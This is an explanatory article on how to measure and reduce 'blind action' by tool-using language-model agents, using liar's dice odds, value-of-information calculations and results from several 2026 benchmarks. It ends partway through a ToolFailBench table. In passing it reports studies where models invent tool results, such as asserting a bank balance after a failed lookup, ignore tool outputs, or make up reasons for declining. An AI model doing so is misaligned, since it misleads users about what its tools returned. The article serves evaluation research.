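# Acting without checking: how to measure and reduce blind action by language-model agents

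## What it means for an agent to act without checking

A language-model agent is a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, running in a loop in which it can call tools, see the results and take actions. The tools might search the web, open files, query a database or calculate a probability. In most set-ups the agent doesn't have to use them. It can place a bet without calling the odds calculator it has, or edit a file it has never opened. This is often harmless because the agent already has the information it needs. Blind action is when the agent acts on a guess and an easy check would have changed its decision.

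Results alone are a poor guide to whether an agent checked before acting, because a bet can win or lose either way. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) point out in *Instrumenting Failure*, a study of language models playing card and dice games, that evaluations which score only task success cannot distinguish a sound decision from a lucky one.

### How a tool-using agent works

A run starts with a prompt that gives the task, the current situation and a list of the available tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The model reads the prompt and can respond by requesting a tool. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, but never runs the tool itself. Outside code carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation.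 The model then continues, perhaps with another request, until it produces a final answer or the run stops for some other reason.

Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* uses a question about the weather in San Francisco as its worked example. The model requests a tool called get_weather with that location, the developer's code looks up the weather and returns "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy", and the model writes its reply from that result. By default, the model can either call a tool or respond directly on every turn, but developers can force a call.

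A model can guess within a tool call as well as in place of one, as a small example in the same documentation shows. If the user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, the model may fill in New York instead of asking. The call then succeeds and returns an accurate forecast, possibly for the wrong city.

An agent's harness is the software that passes requests and results back and forth. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing "an agent" means testing the harness and the model together, so either may be the cause of a missing check. OpenAI's *Trace grading* defines a trace as the end-to-end log of a run's decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. The outcome is separate from the trace. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Detecting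 blind action requires the trace, because the outcome doesn't show what the agent looked at before it acted.

### An example: two fours in liar's dice

Liar's dice is a bluffing game that makes the problem easy to quantify. In a two-player version, each player rolls five dice in secret and looks only at their own. They take turns to bid on all ten dice together, for instance "at least three fours". Each new bid must raise the number of dice, or keep the same number and raise the face. Instead of raising, a player may challenge the last bid, and both then reveal their dice. The bidder wins the round if the bid is true, and otherwise the challenger wins. This version has no wild dice, though many others let ones count as any face.

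The agent sees its own dice and the bids so far. It also has an optional odds tool, which takes the number of unseen dice and the number of matches required and returns a probability.

Suppose the agent holds exactly two fours. "At least three fours" is then true if the opponent has at least one. A fair die misses four with probability 5/6, so all five of the opponent's dice miss with probability (5/6)^5 = 3125/7776, or 40.2%. Hence:

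P(at least three fours) = 1 − (5/6)^5 = 4651/7776 ≈ 59.8%

For "at least four fours" the opponent needs two or more, so the case of exactly one four has to come off as well. Any of the five dice could be the one that shows it, which gives 5 × (1/6) × (5/6)^4 = 3125/7776, by coincidence the same 40.2%:

P(at least four fours) = 1 − 3125/7776 − 3125/7776 = 1526/7776 ≈ 19.6%

| Bid, with two fours in hand | Fours the opponent must hold | Chance that the bid is true |
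|---|---|---|
| At least two fours | none | 100% |
| At least three fours | one or more | 59.8% |
| At least four fours | two or more | 19.6% |
| At least five fours | three or more | 3.5% |

Raising the bid by one turns a bid that is probably true into one that is false about four times in five. A player can easily make this raise without calculating the odds. For example, a player who sees that two of the five visible dice are fours might reason that four of all ten probably are, and so bid four fours, which has a 19.6% chance of being true.

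These figures assume that the opponent's dice are fair and independent and that the agent knows nothing about them, which is true only until the opponent bids. Kingston and colleagues include a one-die version of the game among their tests, and note that it requires a player to update its estimate of the hidden dice as bids come in. Suppose the opponent opens with "at least one four" and bids on fours only when holding one. Then "at least three fours" is certain, and the probability of "at least four fours" rises to 1526/4651, or 32.8%. The same bid from a habitual bluffer would change the odds much less. The odds tool doesn't account for bids, so its answer is only a starting point once the opponent has bid.

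A bid with a 19.6% chance of being true is not always a bad one, since the opponent may let it pass and bluffing is a large part of the game. The problem is making that bid without knowing the odds.

### Checks, committing actions and blind action

A check is a step, such as a tool call, that an agent takes to get information before deciding. Examples include calling the odds tool, reading a file before changing it, and asking the user which city they mean. A committing action is a step, such as a bid, bet, answer or edit, that has consequences and is hard or impossible to undo.

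An unchecked action is a committing action with no relevant check before it. For example, an agent that looks up the rules of liar's dice and then bids four fours has made a tool call, but it has not checked the odds of its bid.

An unchecked action is blind only if the agent needed a check at that point. An agent holding two fours can bid "at least two fours" without calling a tool, because the bid is already true. Whether it needs a check before bidding "at least three fours" depends on the model. A model that reliably works out 1 − (5/6)^5 in its own reasoning doesn't need the tool, but one that tends to get the calculation wrong does worse without it. Both models' traces may show the same bid with no tool call, even though only the weaker model acted blindly.

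Skipping a tool call is not in itself a fault, and a test that treats it as one will encourage needless calls. Anthropic's team wanted the model in Claude.ai to search the web for things like the weather, but to answer from existing knowledge when asked who founded Apple. If they had tested only whether the model searched when it should, they might have ended up with one that searched for almost everything. They wrote test questions for both cases, and getting the balance right still took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the test. Each needless call also adds at least one round trip, and on a trivial request the wait can be longer than the work itself. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after the check instead of before it, minus the time and other resources the check uses.

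### Gathering information and advancing the task

In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) distinguished pragmatic actions, which bring someone physically closer to a goal, from epistemic actions, which guide later actions by uncovering information that is hidden or hard to compute mentally. They criticized theories of planning for dealing almost entirely with pragmatic actions.

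Their evidence came from Tetris, the video game in which shapes fall one at a time and the player slides and rotates them to fill rows. The player can also drop a shape straight to the bottom. In about 1% of drops, players first slid the shape to the side wall and back. This is a wasteful way to position the shape, because it takes the shape away from its intended column. Kirsh and Maglio explain the detour as a way to count squares from the wall and make sure that the shape was above the right column.

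The drop heights support this interpretation. Intermediate players dropped shapes from an average of 13.2 squares up, but from 19.0 squares when they had gone to the wall first; for experts, the averages were 15.7 and 20.1. Columns are harder to judge from higher up, and players have more time to spare when the shape is high. If the detour were just a slip of the fingers, there would be no obvious reason for it to become more common with height. The players checked selectively, more often when a mistake was more likely and they had more time to check, which is roughly what we would want from an agent with an odds tool.

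*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies the distinction to language-model agents. Its argument is conceptual, with no experiments, but it clarifies what an agent can do before committing. The agent can acquire evidence it lacks, transform evidence it has into a more usable form, or probe, which means provoking a response and observing it. It can also commit at once, which is sometimes the right choice. The odds tool transforms evidence, since it turns "five unseen dice, two fours needed" into 19.6% without revealing the opponent's dice. Peeking under the opponent's cup would acquire evidence.

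Probing actions can be hard to classify as either epistemic or pragmatic. A low opening bid may gather information by drawing a revealing reply from the opponent, but it is also a move the agent cannot take back. Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, objects to Kirsh and Maglio's scheme because the two categories overlap so much that something seems wrong with the division. The overlap complicates counting blind actions but does not prevent it, because a bid can inform the next bid but cannot count as its own check.

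A harder problem is that an action alone does not reveal its purpose. The same search might settle a pending decision or be mere habit. Because a list of tool calls does not show which, Liu and colleagues want the trace to record the decision the agent faced, its evidence before and after the step, and the change it expected the step to make. Kirsh and Maglio had earlier found a similar difficulty with people. To estimate how much a rotation in Tetris helps a player, an observer has to know what the player is computing at that moment. Similarly, in the dice case, the value of the odds tool depends on how well the particular model does the arithmetic.

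### Failures that look like blind action in the final score

Suppose the agent bids four fours, the opponent challenges, and the agent loses. It may have lost because it skipped the odds tool, but several other faults can cause the same loss, and calling tools more often would not fix them.

The agent may have called the tool, received 19.6%, and bid as if the number were higher. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), a set of 1,000 test tasks, labels skipped tools separately from ignored results, invented output and needless calls. On the tasks that required a tool, the small model Qwen2.5-7B skipped it 28.5% of the time and ignored its result 5.1% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, skipped it 20.6% of the time and ignored its result 30.4% of the time. The distinction matters because an instruction to call the tool more often targets Qwen's main weakness but not Llama's.

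An agent can also invent a result. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that returned nothing usable. For example, a user might ask for a bank balance and the tool would return garbled characters. The model would be fabricating if it then gave a balance of $4,182.30 instead of reporting that the lookup had failed. With a prompt typical of deployed systems, 14.1% of responses were dishonest, meaning that the model either asserted a value the tool had not supplied or made up a reason for declining. The rate was zero when the tool returned an explicit error, and 45.3% when it reported success but had blanked out the value. Every run included a check, so counting missing tool calls would not have detected the dishonest responses.

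An agent can also settle on one interpretation too early. It may run three searches but choose an interpretation after the first and fit the later results to it. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, use the term premature commitment only for early settling that prevents useful revision. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) gives a visual example, in which agents uncover an image of a handwritten digit piece by piece. Several named the digit after uncovering too little of it, perhaps because a familiar stroke suggested an answer.

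An agent that settles early on an answer may be right or wrong, and it is hard to tell which from the model's internal activations. Mehta and Datta ran Llama-3.1-70B about ten times on each of 100 questions and compared its activations across runs at the same step, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. Average similarity was 0.90 on questions the model nearly always got right and 0.93 on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

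Finally, an agent may act the same way whatever the situation, such as opening with "at least three fours" whether it holds two fours or none. Kingston and colleagues measure this with the state-blind share, the share of decisions at which the action stays the same across prompts that differ in what the agent can see. This behavior can coincide with blind action, but an agent could also call the odds tool on every turn and still make the same bid. A single trace will not show this pattern, because "at least three fours" is a sensible bid when the agent holds two fours.

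## Deciding when a check was needed

An agent that seldom uses its search tool may be guessing, or it may already know the answers. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to describe 500 entities from real chatbot conversations. When the model could choose whether to search the web, it searched for 32% of them. Skipping the other searches barely affected its average score, which was 0.85 out of 1 with no search tool, 0.85 when it could choose, and 0.86 when it had to search every time. Testers therefore need to define when a check was needed before they can count blind actions.

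### The value of a check

Decision theory has such a standard in the value of information. *Value of Information* (2026), which applies it to an agent's choice between asking the user a question and acting at once, traces the idea to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966. For a single check:

Value of the check = expected payoff of the best action after the result − expected payoff of the best action now − cost of the check

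The first term is an average over the results that might come back, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

Suppose the liar's dice player with the odds tool knows that its bid has either a 59.8% or a 19.6% chance of being true but can't tell which, perhaps because it has lost track of how many more fours it needs. It considers the two equally likely. A true bid has a payoff of +1, a false bid −1, and declining to bid 0. (The zero is a simplification, because a real player would have to challenge or make some other bid.) A bid with chance p of being true then has an expected payoff of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1.

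| | If the chance is 59.8% | If the chance is 19.6% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid | +0.196 | −0.608 | −0.206 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use the tool, then choose | +0.196 | 0 | +0.098 |

Without checking, the agent should decline the bet and get 0. If it uses the tool, it bids only when the odds are good, and its expected payoff is 0.098 before subtracting the cost of the check. The check is therefore worth making if it costs less than 0.098, about a tenth of the stake.

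All of the gain comes from the case where the result changes what the agent does. If a true bid paid +5 instead of +1, bidding would have a positive expected payoff even at 19.6%, so the agent should bid either way. The tool would then be worth nothing, even though the agent would be just as unsure of the odds. At the original payoffs, the tool is worth most when bidding and declining have about the same expected payoff, not when the agent is most unsure. This happens when the agent is 76% confident of the better odds, and the tool is then worth 0.148.

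These figures depend on the agent's own beliefs, which is a problem for a tester using them to judge the agent. An agent that is 95% sure its bid has a 59.8% chance of succeeding will value the check at only 0.03 and bid without it. If the true chance is 19.6%, it loses 0.608 on average. A tester who calculated the check's value from the agent's stated confidence would excuse the agent for skipping it, even though overconfident agents are the kind that act blindly.

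Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, ran into this with questions that a model could answer from memory or after one search. They discount the reward for the delay by a factor γ, so searching is the better choice when

γ × (chance of being right after searching) ≥ (chance of being right from memory)

With γ = 0.9 and 80% accuracy after a search, for example, the model should search whenever its chance of answering correctly from memory is 72% or lower. The rule needs an accurate estimate of that chance. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, the model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 0.618 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ding and colleagues cut the gap to 0.029 by using questions with known answers to rescale the stated confidence.

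A free check can't hurt a lone decision-maker with sound judgment, who can always ignore the result. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, credits this finding to Blackwell and Howard, then examines how it fails when checking changes the situation. For example, opening a message can trigger a read receipt, and a one-shot laboratory test uses up its sample. In liar's dice, an opponent who saw the agent use its calculator might also learn something. The formula should include such effects along with time and fees.

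### Building the need into the task

The simplest way to label whether a check was needed is to write tasks that nobody could answer without the tool. In their work on fabricated results, Sethi and colleagues used 1,024 questions about 16 fictional company and hospital systems, such as what the balance of account ACCT-88213-K is. The account doesn't exist outside the test, so no model can have memorized its balance. Soni instead has the tool return values that contradict what a model has probably memorized.

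Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, added a range of difficulty, with easy, medium and hard tasks in each of their 18 test environments. An easy task might ask for 235 × 48 or the capital of France, while a hard one might ask for a product in the trillions or a detail of an invented event. They ran every task without tools to confirm that the levels behaved as intended.

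This method is reliable at the extremes but weak between them. A model clearly can't guess an invented bank balance, so its good behavior there is little evidence of how it will handle a sum it gets right seven times in ten. On Sun and colleagues' medium tasks, most models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, so no single label fits all of them. Fixed levels also go out of date, because arithmetic that is too hard for one model may be easy for its successor.

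### Asking a judge

Other researchers have people or a strong language model read each question and decide whether it calls for a tool. The criteria tend to be general. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) prints a prompt from the MetaTool benchmark that lists four usual reasons for needing a tool: live or external data, specialized inputs or outputs, domain tasks beyond a language model's abilities, and personalization. One example question in the prompt is whether hackers could exploit any loopholes in the user's website, which is an easy case because no model can inspect a website from memory.

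The phrase "beyond a language model's abilities" is a problem because models differ in their abilities. Nobody can tell from reading "867 × 671" whether a particular model will get it right. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) attributes to Wang and colleagues the stricter criterion that an agent should call a tool only when its own reasoning can't resolve the uncertainty. This is closer to what we want, but a judge who sees only the question can't apply it.

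### Computing the value with a solver

If a problem is small enough, a program can calculate the exact value of each piece of information. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Questions to Decisions* for 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling rides for two vehicles. The agent starts with incomplete records and can question an operator who knows the missing facts. For each fact, a solver finds the plan that does least badly whether or not the fact holds, and the fact's value is the most that this plan could still lose.

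That is a worst-case measure, known as minimax regret. It needs no probabilities, so it is useful when nobody knows how likely a fact is. In the dice bid, declining could forgo at most 0.196 while bidding could lose 0.608, so the odds tool's value is the smaller figure, 0.196. The earlier figure was half as large because it included an even chance that the odds were bad. Because the worst-case measure leaves out probabilities, it can overstate the value of checking for something improbable.

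Tang and colleagues' candy-blending task shows why a solver can be better than intuition for deciding when an agent should ask. The best blend stays the same at the true price of glucose syrup, so the agent gains nothing by asking about it, even though that price cuts the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800. The maltose price is worth asking about because it does change the best blend.

How much a fact matters can also change during a run. In the ride-scheduling task, one vehicle has to be back by 10:00. If the agent has only the records, not knowing this could make its plan worse by 0.353, on a scale where 1 is a plan that can't be carried out. Once the agent has learned everything else, the figure drops to 0.007. For a 25-minute limit on rides, the figure rises from 0 to 0.141. The label "needed" therefore has to apply to a particular decision, given what the agent knew at that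 point, and not to a tool or a question in general.

The four models that Tang and colleagues tested were not good at telling which facts mattered. They uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't.

Zhang's solver can also count a check as a mistake. In his test worlds, the agent may read records and then travel back in time to change something, but it can't change what it has already read. In the 30 worlds with a record that is best left unread, perfect play succeeds 90% of the time, an agent that never reads anything succeeds 66% of the time, and one that reads everything succeeds only 40% of the time. Ranking agents by their number of checks would wrongly place the one that reads everything above the one that reads nothing. Kingston and colleagues likewise score value of information, among other properties, in small games with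 known solutions.

This method is impractical for most real tasks because someone has to write down every option, payoff and possible fact, which is feasible for two vehicles but not for editing a large codebase. A solver also does arithmetic perfectly and effortlessly, so it would give the odds tool a value of zero on every bid. In the worked example, the tool had value only because the agent couldn't reliably calculate the odds itself. A solver can work out the value of looking under the opponent's cup, but to value a calculation tool, the tester must first measure how often the model gets the calculation wrong.

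### Testing the same model without the tool

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured whether a model needed a tool to answer a given question. They asked the model the question ten times without tools, at temperature 0.7 so that its answers could vary. They counted the tool as unnecessary for that model on that question if all ten answers were right, and as necessary if any were wrong.

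They tested four fairly small models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The 4,000 arithmetic problems ranged from 21 + 59 to products of three-digit numbers and sums of up to 39 terms. The factual questions were the 817 in TruthfulQA, an existing test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Qwen3-8B needed a calculator on 14% of the arithmetic problems and Llama-3.2-3B on 52%, so one set of labels could not have suited both.

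Cheng and colleagues then offered each model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it made a call. Models either made a call they didn't need or failed to make one they needed on 26.5–54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of the factual questions. The two middle columns below, calculated from their counts, show the two kinds of error separately.

| Model | Needed the tool | Skipped it when needed | Called it when not needed | Need and action disagreed |
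|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 24% | 45% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 70% | 15% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 74% | 14% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% | 75% | 31% | 54% |
| **TruthfulQA** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 68% | 18% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 60% | 34% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 57% | 21% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27% | 74% | 17% | 33% |

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have similar arithmetic totals in the last column, but Qwen3-8B mostly made needless calculator calls, while Llama-3.1-8B skipped the calculator on about three-quarters of the problems where it needed one. Only Llama-3.1-8B has a serious problem with blind action on arithmetic. However, Qwen3-8B isn't reliably cautious, since it skipped 68% of the searches it needed on the factual questions.

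The ten-out-of-ten rule is strict. A model that gets a problem right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of ten correct answers in a row, so the rule would count 40% of such problems as needing a calculator. When Cheng and colleagues increased the number of runs from five to fifteen, the average share of arithmetic problems that needed a tool rose from 26.2% to 34.7%. They intend stricter settings to demand more consistency. "Needed" therefore has no fixed meaning until the tester decides how reliable the agent has to be, which should depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

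Also, the runs that tested whether a call was needed used random sampling, while in the runs with tools the model always produced its most likely next word. A model that fails once in ten random attempts might still give the right answer when it always picks the most likely word, so some of the skipped calls in the table were probably harmless.

### Signs of need inside the model

Cheng and colleagues next looked in the models' internal activations for information about whether the tool was needed. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that separate two groups of questions along a direction in the activations. One probe predicted whether the model needed the tool, and another predicted whether the model was about to call it. They scored both with a correlation coefficient that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

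For most of the models, the need probe passed 0.4 across large parts of the network on arithmetic, but in far fewer places on TruthfulQA, where a question's wording gives little clue to its difficulty. The call probe did well on both. But at the last layer and last word of the prompt, where the model selects its next word, the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, so the internal signal for needing a tool was largely unrelated to the signal for calling one. The same was true of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

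Cheng and colleagues then traced individual questions through Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In most cases where a model made an unneeded call or skipped a needed one, the probe had predicted the need correctly. They call this a knowing-doing gap. To test the probe, they forced or blocked calls on new questions according to its predictions. Disagreement between need and action on arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On the factual questions, it fell from 30.5% to 19.9% and from 28.7% to 15.9%, respectively.

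It may be too strong to say that the model knows when it needs the calculator. The researchers trained the probe on the correct labels, which the model never had, and a probe that detected only the length of a sum could do well on arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence from the need probe is only correlational. The improvement for Qwen3-8B is also less impressive than it looks, because that model needed the calculator on so few problems that taking it away would have reduced disagreement to about 14%. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is better evidence, because taking its calculator away would have left disagreement at around 41%, compared with the 14.8% that the probe achieved.

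Sun and colleagues also found that probes could predict need in six models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their hard tasks often contain much larger numbers or longer procedures than their easy ones, so the same doubt applies.

Cheng and colleagues asked each model, before it started, whether it needed a tool. On arithmetic, the answers correlated only weakly with actual need (0.07 to 0.23), and Llama-3.1-8B said it needed no tool for any of the 817 factual questions. Asking also changed what the models did next. Qwen3-8B changed its decision about calling the calculator on 49% of the arithmetic problems. A tester who adds such a question to the prompt is therefore no longer observing the agent's ordinary behavior.

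### When the tool would not have helped

A model that fails without a tool may also fail with it. Wu and colleagues therefore separate need from utility, which is how much the tool changes the score. They ran each model with no tool, with compulsory tool use, and with a free choice. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, 350 of the 500 descriptions were poor enough without a search to count as needing one. Searching improved only 44% of those, and it worsened 32% of the 150 that were already good.

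Using a calculator can also lower a model's score. Llama-3.2-3B called one on 97% of a set of word problems with large numbers and scored 0.02 out of 1. When Wu and colleagues allowed it calls on only 20% of the problems, its score rose to 0.14. By the ten-run rule, a model this weak would need a calculator on almost every problem, but telling it to use one would do more harm than good because its main fault is in how it handles the tool.

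A useful label therefore requires multiple runs with the tool and multiple runs without it. Wu and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 could have scored 0.94 on the descriptions, instead of 0.85, if it had searched only when searching helped. They describe this as an upper bound that relies on hindsight. Part of the gap may be luck, because GPT-5.5's answers vary between runs, and picking the better of two attempts raises the average score even if searching doesn't help.

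Ten runs with the odds tool and ten without would still leave doubt about whether the tool helps on a single question. Suppose a model is right seven times out of ten without the tool and ten out of ten with it. If the tool made no difference, all three failures would fall in the runs without it about one time in ten by chance. A tester can run more trials or pool similar decisions, such as every bid that needs two more matches from five unseen dice.

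## Recording checks and counting blind actions

Once a tester knows which decisions needed a check, they still have to find out which ones got one. The tester lists the committing actions, decides which checks count for each, sets how long a check stays valid, logs calls where the software runs them, and then counts the blind actions. A mistake in any of the first four steps will distort the rate of blind action, however careful the counting is.

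### Matching checks to actions

In liar's dice, the committing actions are bids and challenges. A question-answering task usually has only one, the final answer, while a coding task may have one for every edit. The tester should decide which actions count as committing before looking at any runs, because that choice determines the denominator of every rate.

For each action, the tester then writes down which tool calls, with which arguments, would count as a check. An agent that holds two fours and is about to bid "at least four fours" needs the probability of two or more fours among five unseen dice. If it mistakenly asks for one or more, the tool returns 59.8% instead of 19.6%. If the log recorded only the tool's name, the tester would still count this call as a check.

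Agents often fail to recover from a call with the wrong arguments. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) intercepted the first tool call of a run and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, each with one altered and one unaltered run, the swap raised the share of wrong answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. In pairs where no call in the altered run raised a validation error, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for an agent to notice the problem and repeat the call correctly.

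### How long a check stays valid

The chance of two or more fours among five dice is always 19.6%. An agent that looked it up in the first round and still has the result in its context doesn't need to call the tool again in the tenth. A file read is valid until someone changes the file, but a share price may be out of date within seconds.

Many facts have no obvious cutoff for when an agent should check them again. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built the TicToc dataset from 1,864 conversations, in settings from archival records to stock markets. They made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the user's last question, and asked people whether the agent should call a tool again or answer from what it had. The annotators gave a clear verdict on only 54% of the versions. A tester therefore has to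 choose a time limit for each kind of fact, and should report how much the blind-action rate changes when the limit is halved or doubled.

Models themselves are poor at this judgment. Even with a timestamp on every message, none of the 18 models tested scored above 65% on the clear cases, where guessing would score 50%. The timestamps led most of them to call tools more often, including when the earlier result was still good.

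### Logging calls where they run

The log should come from the software that executes the calls, because a model can describe a call that never happened. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a shared format for such logs, treats running a tool as a separate operation from the model's request for it. The system in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) signs a receipt for every call with a key the model can't access, so the model can't forge one. For a test on dice games, an ordinary log the agent can't edit should be enough.

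Each log entry needs the call's arguments, result, time and outcome. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) distinguishes four outcomes: the call completed, it returned an error, the software rejected it before running it, or the tool crashed during it. Usually only a completed call is a check, but an error such as "file not found" may also tell the agent what it needed to know.

Logging only the calls that run would miss many failed attempts. In 80,036 runs of a coding agent, *StateMirror* (2026) found 9,595 hallucinated tool calls, meaning calls that didn't match the actual state of the project or its tools. The harness rejected 4,880 of them before they ran, and the other 4,715 failed when they ran.

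The log should also record the version of the tools. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, a study of agents that read electronics datasheets, Ye and Lin (2026) repeated a test after an update to their document tools. GPT-5.1 made more calls to navigate the document on 10 of the 11 questions they could compare, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed little. Anyone comparing the runs without knowing about the update might have concluded that GPT-5.1 had become more careful.

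### Three rates and a worked example

The three basic rates are:

Unchecked-action rate = unchecked actions ÷ all committing actions

Blind-action rate = unchecked actions that needed a check ÷ all committing actions that needed a check

Needless-call rate = decisions that needed no check but had a call ÷ all decisions that needed no check

Suppose an agent makes 400 bids over 40 games of liar's dice, with these invented results:

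| | Relevant call | No relevant call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed a check | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Needed no check | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Total | 130 | 270 | 400 |

The blind-action rate is 150/250, or 60%, and the needless-call rate is 30/150, or 20%. The unchecked-action rate is 270/400, or 67.5%, but 120 of those 270 bids were harmless. The unchecked-action rate is easy to calculate because nobody has to decide which bids needed a check, but for the same reason it is a poor measure of whether the agent has a problem.

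The blind-action and needless-call rates should be reported together, because an agent that calls the odds tool before every bid has a blind-action rate of zero but a needless-call rate of 100%. Simple agreement, the share of bids on which the agent's choice to check or not matched the need, would hide this. The agent in the example acted appropriately on 220 of 400 bids, or 55%, whereas one that always called the tool would score 62.5%, just because that share of the bids needed a check.

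TicToc's score avoids this by averaging the share of needed checks that the agent made and the share of unneeded checks that it left out. The agent in the example gets (40% + 80%)/2 = 60%, and an agent that always or never calls the tool gets 50%. A single score makes it easy to rank models, but this one gives both kinds of error equal weight, which is wrong if a blind bid does much more harm than an unneeded call.

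### The margin of error

If the 250 bids that needed a check were independent, the 95% margin on the blind-action rate would be

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 250) = 0.061, or about ±6 percentage points.

Bids in the same game are probably not independent, because an agent that ignores the tool on its first bid may ignore it for the rest of the game. The design effect measures how much this correlation inflates the variance. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives the usual approximation, 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. The example has 6.25 relevant bids per game, so a correlation of 0.19 would give a design effect of about 2. The margin of error would then grow by a factor of √2, to about ±9 points.

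With real data, the tester can calculate clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for questions that come in related groups. These standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, so 40 games is slightly too few. Playing more games reduces the margin of error more than playing longer ones. At the same correlation, doubling the number of games would cut the margin from 8.6 to 6.1 points, while doubling the bids per game would cut it only to 7.7.

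None of this accounts for mistakes about which bids needed a check. If the model could have worked out the odds reliably without a check on 40 of the 150 bids counted as blind, the blind-action rate would fall by nearly 8 points to 52% (110/210). That change is about as large as the margin of error.

### Weighting by stated confidence

A blind bid is more worrying when the agent is sure of it, because neither the agent nor anyone relying on it has a reason to look again. If the agent states how likely it thinks each bid is to be true, the tester can weight the count:

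Confidence-weighted blind-action rate = sum of stated confidence over the blind actions ÷ all committing actions that needed a check

Suppose one agent is 90% confident in 100 of its 150 blind bids and 30% confident in the other 50. Its weighted rate is (90 + 15)/250, or 42%. A second agent also makes 150 blind bids, but is 90% confident in only 50 of them and 30% confident in the other 100, so its weighted rate is (45 + 30)/250, or 30%. The unweighted rate is 150/250, or 60%, for both. The second agent may be bluffing on many of its bids and know that they are long shots.

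The weights are useful only if stated confidence varies. In Ye and Lin's runs it was mostly above 0.9, and multiplying everything by about 0.95 adds no information. In a dice game, where the true odds are known, the tester could instead weight each blind bid by how far the agent's stated confidence exceeds the true probability. An agent that gives "at least four fours" an 80% chance when the true figure is 19.6% would add 0.604 to the sum. The tester should ask for the agent's confidence after the bid, ideally in a separate copy of the conversation, because asking beforehand can change the decision.

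### ToolFailBench

Soni's ToolFailBench applies a similar count to 19 models. It has 200 tasks in each of five fields: finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In every field, 150 tasks require a tool and 50 are controls that the model should answer directly. In the finance prompt's examples, a request for Nvidia's price-to-earnings ratio requires a tool, and a request to explain dollar-cost averaging doesn't.

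The tools return values that contradict those a model would probably give without them, such as $247.83 for a share price it would put at about $180. The model first decides whether to call a tool. If it makes a valid call, the test software adds the result to the conversation, and the model then writes its answer with the tools switched off.

The four failure labels are Tool-Skip, Result-Ignore, Output-Fabrication and Unnecessary-Tool-Use. Tool-Skip means the model made no valid call that the software ran, and Output-Fabrication means it added invented details, such as figures or dates, to a result it received.

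A rule-based classifier and two language models, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, each label every trace. The majority label is final, and when all three disagree, the classifier's label is used. The language models are included because a rule that looks for an exact value can miss a faithful paraphrase. Together they overruled the classifier in 8.4% of cases. The average share of tool-required tasks counted as done correctly was 75% with their votes and 71% without.

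Raw agreement was only 89% even for Tool-Skip, which should be the easiest label to agree on. Differing definitions may be part of the reason. Any executed call satisfies the rules, while one judge's instructions require a call to the expected tool.

Grok-4.3 did best, with 86.33% of the tool-required tasks correct, though its lead over Grok-4-1-Fast-Reasoning, at 84.11%, could be due to chance. Lower down, several models had similar totals but different faults. All figures here are percentages, and the last column covers the control tasks:

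| Model | Correct | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Fabricated output | Needless calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
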